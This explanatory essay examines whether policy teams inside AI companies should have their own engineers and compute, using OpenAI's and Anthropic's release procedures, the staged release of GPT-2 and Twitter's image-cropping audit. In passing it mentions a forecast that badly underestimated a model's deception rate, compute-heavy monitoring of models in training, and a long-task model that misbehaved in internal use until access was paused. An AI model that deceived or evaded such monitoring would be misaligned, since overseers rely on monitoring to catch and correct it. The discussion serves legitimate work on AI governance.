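# Policy teams with their own engineers and computing power inside AI companies, and their effect on release decisions

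## Who decides on a release, and what engineers and compute could add to a policy team

Companies that train large AI models must decide whether and how to release each new model to the public. A release decision may be to launch, delay, restrict, change or cancel the model, and companies make the same kind of decision about individual product features. Policy staff write the rules that a product should follow, but engineers in other departments usually have the evidence of whether it follows them.

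One proposed remedy is to give policy teams their own engineers and computing power, so that they can test a model without asking the people who built it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest to this. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) described the company's Frontier Red Team, about 15 researchers who worked inside the policy division. A red team tests a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. Whether such a team can change a release depends on how the company decides on releases and who else takes part in the decision.

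### The people around a launch

Product policy staff write the rules for what a product may do and how people may use it. For example, they decide whether a chatbot may write erotica and how it should answer someone who mentions suicide. Public policy staff deal with governments, legislation and public debate. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda includes youth safety, education, the future of work, deepfakes and energy. Outsiders easily confuse the two groups because both are called "policy", but only product policy staff write rules that a new model can break.

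Safety researchers study how models go wrong and look for ways to prevent it. They produce many of a company's evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The product team consists of the managers and engineers who build a product and are responsible for its growth and launch date. They often run A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one, so that the team can compare how the two groups behave. These tests are good for learning which version people come back to, but they are poor at detecting rare harms, and they expose real users to any harms they do detect.

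All of this testing, like training a model and serving it to customers, needs compute, meaning processors and the time to run models on them.

### From finished training to launch

OpenAI has published enough of its procedure for an outsider to follow a model through it. The main document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules linking evaluation results to release decisions and required safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower a risk, such as filters, access limits or further training. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI defined a High level of capability, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical level, at which it also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era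 of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise these rules.

Suppose OpenAI has just finished training a new model. Outsiders may already have tried it, because the company has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. OpenAI's own testers now run automated evaluations to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. To do this, they use its highest settings, the best software tools they can put around it, and a version that almost never refuses, which engineers may have to prepare separately. For each evaluation, the company has fixed in advance a score that suggests a danger level. Slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help.

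These testers' department is harder to identify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin also relayed OpenAI's reply that the team remained.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company. The committee can conclude that the model is below the danger levels or ask for deeper tests. If it concludes that the model has crossed a level, it reviews another report on how the harm could occur, which safeguard blocks each route, and how well each safeguard works. Then it recommends a launch, more testing, or a launch on different terms.

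OpenAI's advisory committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and also controls the resources for carrying out the framework. Leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and can decide without them; OpenAI says the committee has no power to "filibuster". The only check above the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee. The board may reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025), in an update for the Paris AI summit, gave the Safety and Security Committee authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

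Product policy staff have little visible role in this sequence. OpenAI does not list the departments that sit on the advisory committee. Its framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while product policy teams mostly write rules about far smaller harms. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and monitoring. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company complies with Californian and European law and also covers smaller incidents, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For who makes the decision, it refers readers to the 2025 text. The officers who may propose changes to it include the head of preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, but no head of product policy. In the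 OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists policy among the stages at which it assesses risk, but this is not a published right to stop a launch.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists. Test results do not decide a release by themselves at Anthropic either. Anthropic wrote that its release of Claude Opus 4.6 was "informed by the testing" in the model's system card, the account of a model's tests that companies publish at launch. OpenAI also uses "informed by" to describe how its chief executive takes the committee's advice.

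The public launch date can also mislead, because employees use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment for that reason. A policy team that first sees a model in launch week has missed the earlier points when someone could have held it back.

### The argument for a policy team that can test

No single author has made this argument in full. Companies state parts of it in their own documents, and the rest is reconstructed here.

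1. Whoever holds the measurements frames the decision. An executive at a launch meeting works from a summary, and its writers have already chosen which failures to count and which result to put first. OpenAI's testers submit, besides the scores, any "noteworthy observations" that bear on how to read them, so they also judge what is noteworthy. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Goldman that he had put testers under policy to produce evidence for both company decisions and public debate. That evidence guides decisions is therefore on record. That the people who hold it gain influence is an inference, though not a daring one.

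2. A team that must borrow engineers tests late, or tests what the product team chooses. Somebody has to write the test, get hold of the unreleased model and find processor time, and the people who can do this have a launch date to meet. This is reconstruction. The nearest support comes from Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, whose interviews with 26 people working on AI ethics at technology companies turned up a reliance on informal relationships and no settled way of working with product teams. They did not measure delay.

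3. A team's own evaluation turns a worry into a number that people can compare with a threshold. Companies state this nearly in full. OpenAI fixes its warning scores before it runs the tests, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks, found capability thresholds in nine of them. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The number is still only part of the evidence, since OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed the line.

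4. The same team can test a proposed safeguard, and so offer a way to launch. OpenAI requires a method for measuring each safeguard and a level that it must reach, and it asks its advisory committee to keep recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". So the company plainly values an objection that comes with a remedy. It is reconstruction to say that the people who found the problem should also test the remedy, and that they gain standing by doing so.

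5. A repeatable test can become a standing release condition. OpenAI runs its automated suite on every model the framework covers, before deployment, and nine of the twelve companies in the comparison state when evaluations must take place. Once a test has that status, nobody has to ask for it, and anyone who wants to skip it has to explain why. Anthropic's red team is the nearest example on the policy side, because its tests fed the company's safety framework and could trigger tighter controls.

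A recent case at OpenAI illustrates part of this argument, though it involved the company's own testers and not policy staff. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August 2026, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its rules require a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so slowing down was a milder response while the level was still in doubt. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards for release. The company could compare test results with a written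 description of the danger, so nobody had to win an argument about whether the model felt dangerous.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates what such a test can settle. Suppose a product policy team fears that a new chatbot model gives harmful advice to people with eating disorders more often than the old one did. The team writes 2,000 prompts, runs them on both models and counts the answers that break the company's rule. The old model fails 20 times (1.0%) and the new one 50 times (2.5%), a rise of 1.5 percentage points.

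A different set of 2,000 prompts would have given slightly different counts, so the team needs a margin of error. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, each from n prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

which here comes to about 0.41 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the usual 95% interval, from about 0.7 to 2.3 points. Zero lies well outside it, so luck is a poor explanation for the rise. (The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Both models got the same prompts, so an analysis that pairs the answers would probably narrow the interval a little.)

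If the team could borrow an engineer for only an afternoon and ran 100 prompts per model, it would expect, at the same rates, one failure from the old model and two or three from the new. The interval would then run from about −2 to +5 points, and even that is rough because the formula is unreliable with so few failures. A product manager could reply that the new model may well be safer, and the team couldn't rule that out from its results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, it would need around 1,200 prompts per model.

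Suppose the company's rule forbids a launch when the failure rate exceeds 2%. In the large test, the interval around the new model's rate runs from about 1.8% to 3.2%, so the team has shown that the new model is worse than the old one, but not that it breaks the rule. At the same failure rate, the team would need about 3,750 prompts to exclude 2% from the interval. With fewer, the company needs a policy on whether to launch when it cannot tell if a model breaks the rule. OpenAI has such a policy for its gravest risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

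The team then tries a filter. With the filter on, the new model fails 18 times in 2,000, about as often as the old one, but the filter also blocks 30 of 2,000 harmless requests, or 1.5%. The people at the launch meeting can now use these results to compare launching with and without the filter.

The 2.5% failure rate was measured on prompts that the team wrote, so it may not hold for what real users write. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method at OpenAI that uses real ChatGPT conversations instead. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted bad replies of 20 kinds, and after the launch the researchers ran the same count on real traffic to check their forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million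 conversations in total.

Where the rate of a bad behaviour later changed by half or more, the replay method predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. But over all 20 behaviours for one model, GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It also once forecast one kind of deception at one twenty-first of its eventual rate. Release committees could use a tool like this, but they should not rely on any single number from it.

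### Why compute matters

The eating-disorder test takes little computing power. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, 4,000 answers take 4 million tokens.

Testing agents takes far more computing power. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Suppose the team has 500 agent tasks, runs each one 10 times because results vary, and needs a million tokens per run. That makes 5 billion tokens, 1,250 times as many as the chatbot test. At a made-up price of $10 per million tokens, the chatbot test costs $40 and the agent test $50,000. The team pays again for each new version of the model and each safeguard it wants to try. Few companies would make a policy team ask permission to spend $40, but at $50,000 per test, somebody controls the budget. If the product team controls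 it, that team also controls which questions get answered.

Detecting rare failures takes a lot of compute, even in plain conversation. If a model gives n answers without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 200,000, a team would need about 600,000 clean answers, or 600 million tokens at the length assumed above. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the same rate as the limit of its replay method, and the company does not expect the method to measure anything rarer. The paper also makes a direct case for compute, arguing that once engineers have built the system, wider coverage comes from replaying more conversations instead of writing more tests by hand.

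Safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of models in training and testing used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored. A team that recommends such a safeguard is competing with other teams for compute, and it will have to show that the safeguard works.

### Objections

Executives can ignore evidence. OpenAI's rules let them overrule the whole advisory committee, so they can overrule a policy team too, and the practitioners whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed attributed much of what went unchanged to their own lack of authority. But a measurement leaves a written record, which makes it more awkward to overrule than a worry raised in a meeting. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the committee's recommendation. Nothing in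 the five steps, however, prevents determined executives from overruling the evidence.

Testers who depend on a company for their salary may soften a finding that would delay its launch. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives, and that putting one under policy probably helps Anthropic in Washington. If so, the bias could also run the other way, because alarming results are useful to a division that wants lawmakers to take AI risk seriously. In the same article, Herb Lin of Stanford thought the real test was whether the company would put its business second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern, and that nobody could know yet.

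Outside reviewers are a partial answer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, working on the company's premises under rules on disputes and conflicts of interest. But outsiders usually have worse data. When OpenAI's researchers repeated their replay test with public conversations instead of the company's own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor could still use results that accurate, but the best evidence stays with the company's employees.

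A separate testing team costs money and duplicates work. Two groups write similar tests and queue for the same processors, and when their results differ, a launch meeting can turn into a dispute about method. Some duplication is worthwhile because a second team may catch an error in the first team's grader, but it won't if both use the same tools. OpenAI's worst forecast went wrong mainly because its test set-up differed from the live product, and a second team using that set-up would have got the same wrong answer. A sensible compromise would be for the teams to share testing infrastructure but choose their own questions. How much duplication costs in practice is an open question that companies' published documents do not help answer.

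The hardest objection to answer seems to be that companies will focus on what is easy to measure and neglect the rest. More engineers could make this worse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it be "measurable". The company calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and expects to handle much of that risk by monitoring after launch. This may well be right for influence campaigns, which develop over weeks and across many accounts, but it also means that a manipulation score is unlikely to hold up a release. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which engineers adapted their systems to the metrics that a fairness toolkit offered, whether or not those metrics suited the system. A policy team that can count some failures will be tempted to write rules about those. Part of its job is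 to keep asking about the others, such as whether a lonely user is better off after a year with a companion chatbot, which a set of 2,000 prompts cannot show.

### Access, technical capacity and formal authority

Three things are worth looking for in any case where policy or safety staff tried to influence a launch.

Access is permission to use the unreleased model and to see the relevant data, including other teams' results. A team that can only chat with the finished product has much less access than one that can use a version that doesn't refuse requests, or read logs of real conversations.

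A policy team has technical capacity when it has access plus enough engineers and compute of its own to run an evaluation without asking the product team. In the worked example, the policy team had access in both versions, but with capacity it could use 2,000 prompts instead of 100.

Formal authority over a release is a written right to approve it, block it or set conditions on it. OpenAI's senior advisory committee has a written right only to advise. The chief executive has formal authority and does not have to run tests personally to use it.

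People also get their way without any of this, through seniority, friendship or a threat to resign, so a launch that changed after someone objected does not prove that the objector had power. More useful evidence is when the team first got access to the model, whose budget paid for the tests, and what the written procedure allowed the team to do after a bad result.

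## OpenAI's policy team and the staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, long before OpenAI had a safety framework, its policy staff helped hold back the language model GPT-2 for nine months. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages, and could continue a news story or a product review for several paragraphs. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

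OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released only the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI had plenty of sample text and estimated that about half the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it reported no test of whether readers would believe the text. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

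Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction to the decision from academics who work on language, some of whom thought the model was nothing special or that OpenAI wanted publicity. The EFF, a digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers that it had not yet backed up with evidence.

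### Staged release and outside partners

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the main record of what followed. OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. (Older documents call the first two 117M and 345M because OpenAI had miscounted.) The February announcement had no timetable for the larger models. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in its May update, whose first listed author, Miles Brundage, was a research scientist on the Policy team. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* credits him with helping to devise the strategy.

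OpenAI based the May release mostly on judgment. It considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It thought the 355-million-parameter model was much less risky than the full one, and that many other developers could build one like it. The partner studies came too late to inform this release, because OpenAI announced in the same update that it was sharing the two larger models with outside researchers.

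OpenAI needed these partners for skills its staff lacked. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text. CTEC, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. Each partner that signed OpenAI's agreement had to report progress every four weeks and give OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds. The published summary of the agreement gives partners no say over releases.

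Partners like these depend on the company for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that auditors might fear losing early access if they shared unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access.

### August: more caution, and a larger model

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran the first test of credibility. They gave the three largest GPT-2 models the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each write 20 continuations, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two largest models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real articles. In August, OpenAI reported a wider gap for one group of readers, with 72% judging the machine's articles credible and 83%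 the real ones.

OpenAI wrote that results like those of the credibility study made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. Solaiman and colleagues attribute their confidence in the last two releases to other factors: good uses such as code completion and grammar correction, discussions with other researchers, and minimal evidence of misuse.

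That last finding came from watching public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. OpenAI found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and this had declined by mid-May. It found no significant work on building tools for such misuse. The company acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

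Withholding the model also became less effective over time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University replicated it that month, and according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, neither had a background in language modelling. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

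### November: the full model

Before the last release, Kreps and McCain ran a more automated test. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text, but nobody selected the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

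The last two scores were too close to differ significantly, and OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it "more inclined" to release the full model. No other study in the case is linked so directly to a release decision. But Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. In the full model's group, 19 of 200 readers gave their story top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. The usual 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +8 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a sizeable improvement in the best stories. The best stories matter most if a propagandist can generate many and pick a few. The researchers also surveyed the groups one after another, so differences between the readers may have affected the scores.

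OpenAI had also changed what it compared GPT-2 with. It became more cautious in August after comparing the model with real journalism, then less cautious in November after comparing the full model with one that anyone could already download. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second becomes an easier test with every release, because it doesn't count harm that people can already do with the previous model.

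The detection results were less favourable. In May OpenAI had published a simple detector that compared word frequencies. It correctly sorted human from machine text 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for text generated with no limit on the models' choice of words. Detection was much easier when each choice was limited to the 40 most likely options. For the November release the company trained a better detector, based on another language model called RoBERTa. In tests that each used 5,000 human and 5,000 machine passages, it recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell on short passages, and some detectors did no better than guessing on text generated by a method missing from their training.

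Even a detector that is 95% accurate would work poorly on a social network. Suppose people write a million posts and machines write 10,000. If the detector is wrong 5% of the time on each kind, it flags 9,500 machine posts and 50,000 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine posts and 1,000 human ones. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy, and in November it acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone. It released the model anyway, along with the detector. Releasing the detector could help researchers, but it could also help people learn to evade it.

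CTEC tested whether GPT-2 could be trained to produce extremist text. Its researchers gathered writings from white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists, including the manifestos of several mass shooters and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They made four versions of GPT-2 by training it further, or fine-tuning it, on each collection. They then generated about 50 texts from each version, starting with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and compared the vocabulary and topics. Each version's texts used the language of its sources and mostly matched their ideology.

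GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI, missed most of this text but rarely mistook human writing for a machine's. CTEC thought the detector could still help, because flagging even 1% or 2% of one account's posts would give an investigator reason for suspicion. The sample was small, and CTEC had not yet tested whether the propaganda persuaded anyone. It also gave no comparison between sizes of GPT-2, so its study could show that misuse was possible but not how much the last release would add to the risk.

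In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its release plan. But it had set no score in advance that would change the plan, and it went ahead with the last release even though two of the three main results were worrying. By November others had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was continuing partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. A burst of real abuse might have delayed the full model, but it seems unlikely that a survey could have cancelled it.

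### What the policy team could do by itself

Solaiman wrote the report with policy staff, including Brundage and Jack Clark, who later left for Anthropic, and with Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, lead authors on GPT-2's technical paper. Readers cannot tell from the report who did which experiment, or whose engineers and processors produced the detector. The policy staff had access to unreleased models and worked closely with the people who had built them, but that does not establish that they had technical capacity of their own.

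A member of the Policy team later described its work as internal advocacy to help OpenAI meet its policy goals, research for outside readers, and public and private advocacy on AI policy. By this account, the team consulted engineers elsewhere in the company, and the member valued these meetings because they made the team's research technically informed.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage writes that the teams he later led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, started the company's external red teaming and drove its first several system cards. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Red teaming and system cards became regular parts of OpenAI's releases, so the teams changed how the company gathers and publishes evidence. His description of their work doesn't indicate that they had their own engineers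 or compute, or the right to block a launch. In his last role at OpenAI, he advised executives and the board.

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Brundage's job, which once included developing safety testing methods and researching current governance problems, had also narrowed to preparing for AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired senior people from government and politics to run other policy work.

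Brundage announced his resignation in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI. He wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and had already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he doubted OpenAI's leaders would disagree. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, the remaining staff joined other teams, and Brundage worked on handing some projects to the new Mission Alignment team.

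In his farewell message, Brundage urged colleagues to keep raising concerns. He did not say that executives had stopped listening, though a reader quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era* concluded that they had, and the reader may be right. According to Meyer, OpenAI offered to support Brundage's independent work with money, compute credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

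### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI reopened the argument over GPT-2 in early 2025 with *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it had treated existing systems, such as GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected gradual progress, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version of the passage that called the caution "disproportionate", so OpenAI seems to have softened the wording.

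*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage publicly objected to the post. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, the approach it now recommended, and that no part of the decision had assumed a sudden jump to AGI. His larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He read the post as making release the default and treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and Brundage declined to comment further.

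The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive. In its announcement, OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, which do not depend on any theory of how AGI will arrive. The documents give less support to his account of the plan, because in February the company had not published a schedule of steps. OpenAI can fairly point out that it never found the wave of abuse it had feared.

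Clark came to share some of the doubts. In 2024, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted him as saying that the scale and severity of such harms are hard to foresee, and that using imagined risks to justify present policy is problematic. But requiring overwhelming evidence of harm favors release, since most misuse cannot happen until people have the model. Tests before release could show that readers believed GPT-2's text and that fine-tuning could make it produce propaganda, but not whether anyone would bother to misuse it.

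Evidence from after a release can answer that question, but its quality depends on who controls the model. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI could look for abuse only where people discussed it in public, and it could not have taken the model back. OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and gave developers access from June 2020. It reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. Mowshowitz similarly says that a company can release a model more boldly when it can still switch the model off.

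A company can lose that control by accident. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked after 12 days. For the worst dangers, learning from deployment may be unacceptable even if the company keeps control. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that.

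Companies can also learn from using a model internally before they release it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing evaluations had missed these problems. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it let some employees use the model again.

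## Twitter and Facebook: measurement and authority in different hands

OpenAI's policy staff had to guess how people would use GPT-2. Engineers at social media companies had better evidence because they could measure what happened in products that were already running. At Twitter, an in-house ethics team audited a photo-cropping feature that the company had already promised to rely on less. At Facebook, engineers measured the harm caused by how posts were ranked, but public policy staff reviewed their proposals and could hold them back.

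### How Twitter cropped photos

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine-learning model to crop photos, so that previews had a consistent size and people could see more posts at a glance. An earlier system had looked for faces but was prone to errors, according to *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women* (Saint-Vil, 2021). The new model was trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict saliency, meaning how strongly each part of a picture attracts the eye.

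The model gave a saliency score to each point on a grid laid over the photo. The software then trimmed the photo's width or height, keeping the highest-scoring point in the frame. If the left and right halves had almost the same scores, it cropped to the centre. When a photo showed two people and the preview had room for one, the person with the highest-scoring point usually stayed in.

In September 2020 Twitter users began posting image crops that seemed to favour white people. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes an image of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell whose preview showed only McConnell. Other users complained of crops that showed women's bodies instead of their heads. Such examples cannot establish a pattern, because people share the striking ones. One user ran 92 trials with standard portraits on a plain white background and found a preference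 for Black faces.

Twitter had tested the model before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that the company joined pairs of faces, 200 times for each pair of groups, and found no racial or gender bias. But 200 trials give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If the model chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect the bias only about one time in five.

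### The audit

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. Yee and Tantipongpipat worked on Twitter's ethics team, META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability), and Mishra worked on a research team that improved the company's models. They collected photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men.

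For each of the six pairings of these groups, the researchers drew one photo at random from each group, joined them side by side, and recorded which photo contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing. An unbiased model would place that point in each group's photo half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives most of the main results, and the last row comes from the paper.

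| Comparison | Group chosen more often | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The margin of error for each pairing is about 1 percentage point, but it accounts only for chance in which pairs were drawn. Because there were only 213 photos of white women, a different collection of celebrities might have changed the results by more than that.

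Yee and colleagues judged these results by demographic parity, which here means that people from two groups should have about the same chance of staying in the picture. The model fails this standard for group a, compared with group b, if

P(chosen | a) / P(chosen | b) ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is the inequality that the tester will tolerate. For Black and white people the ratio is 46/54, or about 0.85. The model therefore fails if ε is 0.1 and passes if ε is 0.2, and collecting more photos cannot tell anyone which value to use. For men and women the ratio is about 0.72, which fails both.

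The cause was harder to establish. When the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men the racial preference reversed. So the rest of the combined image affected the scores. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which may have made lighter skin stand out more. That would also fit the user's opposite result on a white background, but Yee and colleagues call the explanation speculative.

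The researchers were more confident that the software made small differences worse. It always cropped around the highest-scoring point, even if two people scored almost the same, so it favoured the same person every time anyone posted that photo. They named this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the input with the highest value. The software could instead choose a point at random, with better odds for higher scores, but then users could not predict how their photos would look. It could also average the top few points, but that might centre the crop on the gap between two people.

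The audit found little evidence for the complaint about women's bodies. The researchers examined 100 photos of each sex, selected to make full-body shots more likely. For each sex, at most three crops missed the head, and those crops centred on details such as the number on a sports shirt. The sample was small, and the researchers called for a larger one.

### Why the numbers could not settle it

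Yee and colleagues argued that a crop could do harm even if the model achieved perfect parity. A crop centred on a shirt number may still show a woman's body without her head, and viewers can't tell that the number was the reason. Removing the darker-skinned person from a photo of two software engineers has a different meaning from removing the same person from a photo of two criminals, but a parity measure counts both crops the same way.

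Their deeper objection was to the assumption that every photo has an acceptable crop that a model can predict from eye movements. They thought the person posting the photo should decide how to present the people in it. This is a value judgment that no pairing test could have produced. Twitter could easily act on it by showing the whole photo, which needed no model, though very long or wide photos would be somewhat awkward to display.

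Twitter had already moved in that direction. On October 1, 2020, while still doing further analysis, the company promised to rely less on automatic cropping and give people more control. In March 2021 it began showing standard-shaped photos in full to a small group of users. In May it extended the change to everyone and published the audit, along with the code so that outsiders could repeat it.

The audit therefore did not start the change, though it may have affected how far Twitter went. In October the company was discussing more choices for cropping, and by May it had concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people". Twitter did not say who reached that conclusion. It credited META's researchers with analysis and did not mention their having any right to block a feature.

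The Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed Twitter's openness but thought companies also needed internal teams working on bias and harms. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off roughly half its staff and disbanded META, its own team for this work.

### Facebook's engineers and their reviewers

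Facebook also required every new ranking model to pass a test, but the test measured engagement, meaning how much people like, share, comment on or look at posts. Krishna Gade, who managed engineers on the news feed from 2016 to 2018, described it to Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*. Engineers ran an A/B test of each model and discarded it if engagement fell too much. They got alerts if likes or comments later dropped. A policy team might want a similar standing release condition for harm.

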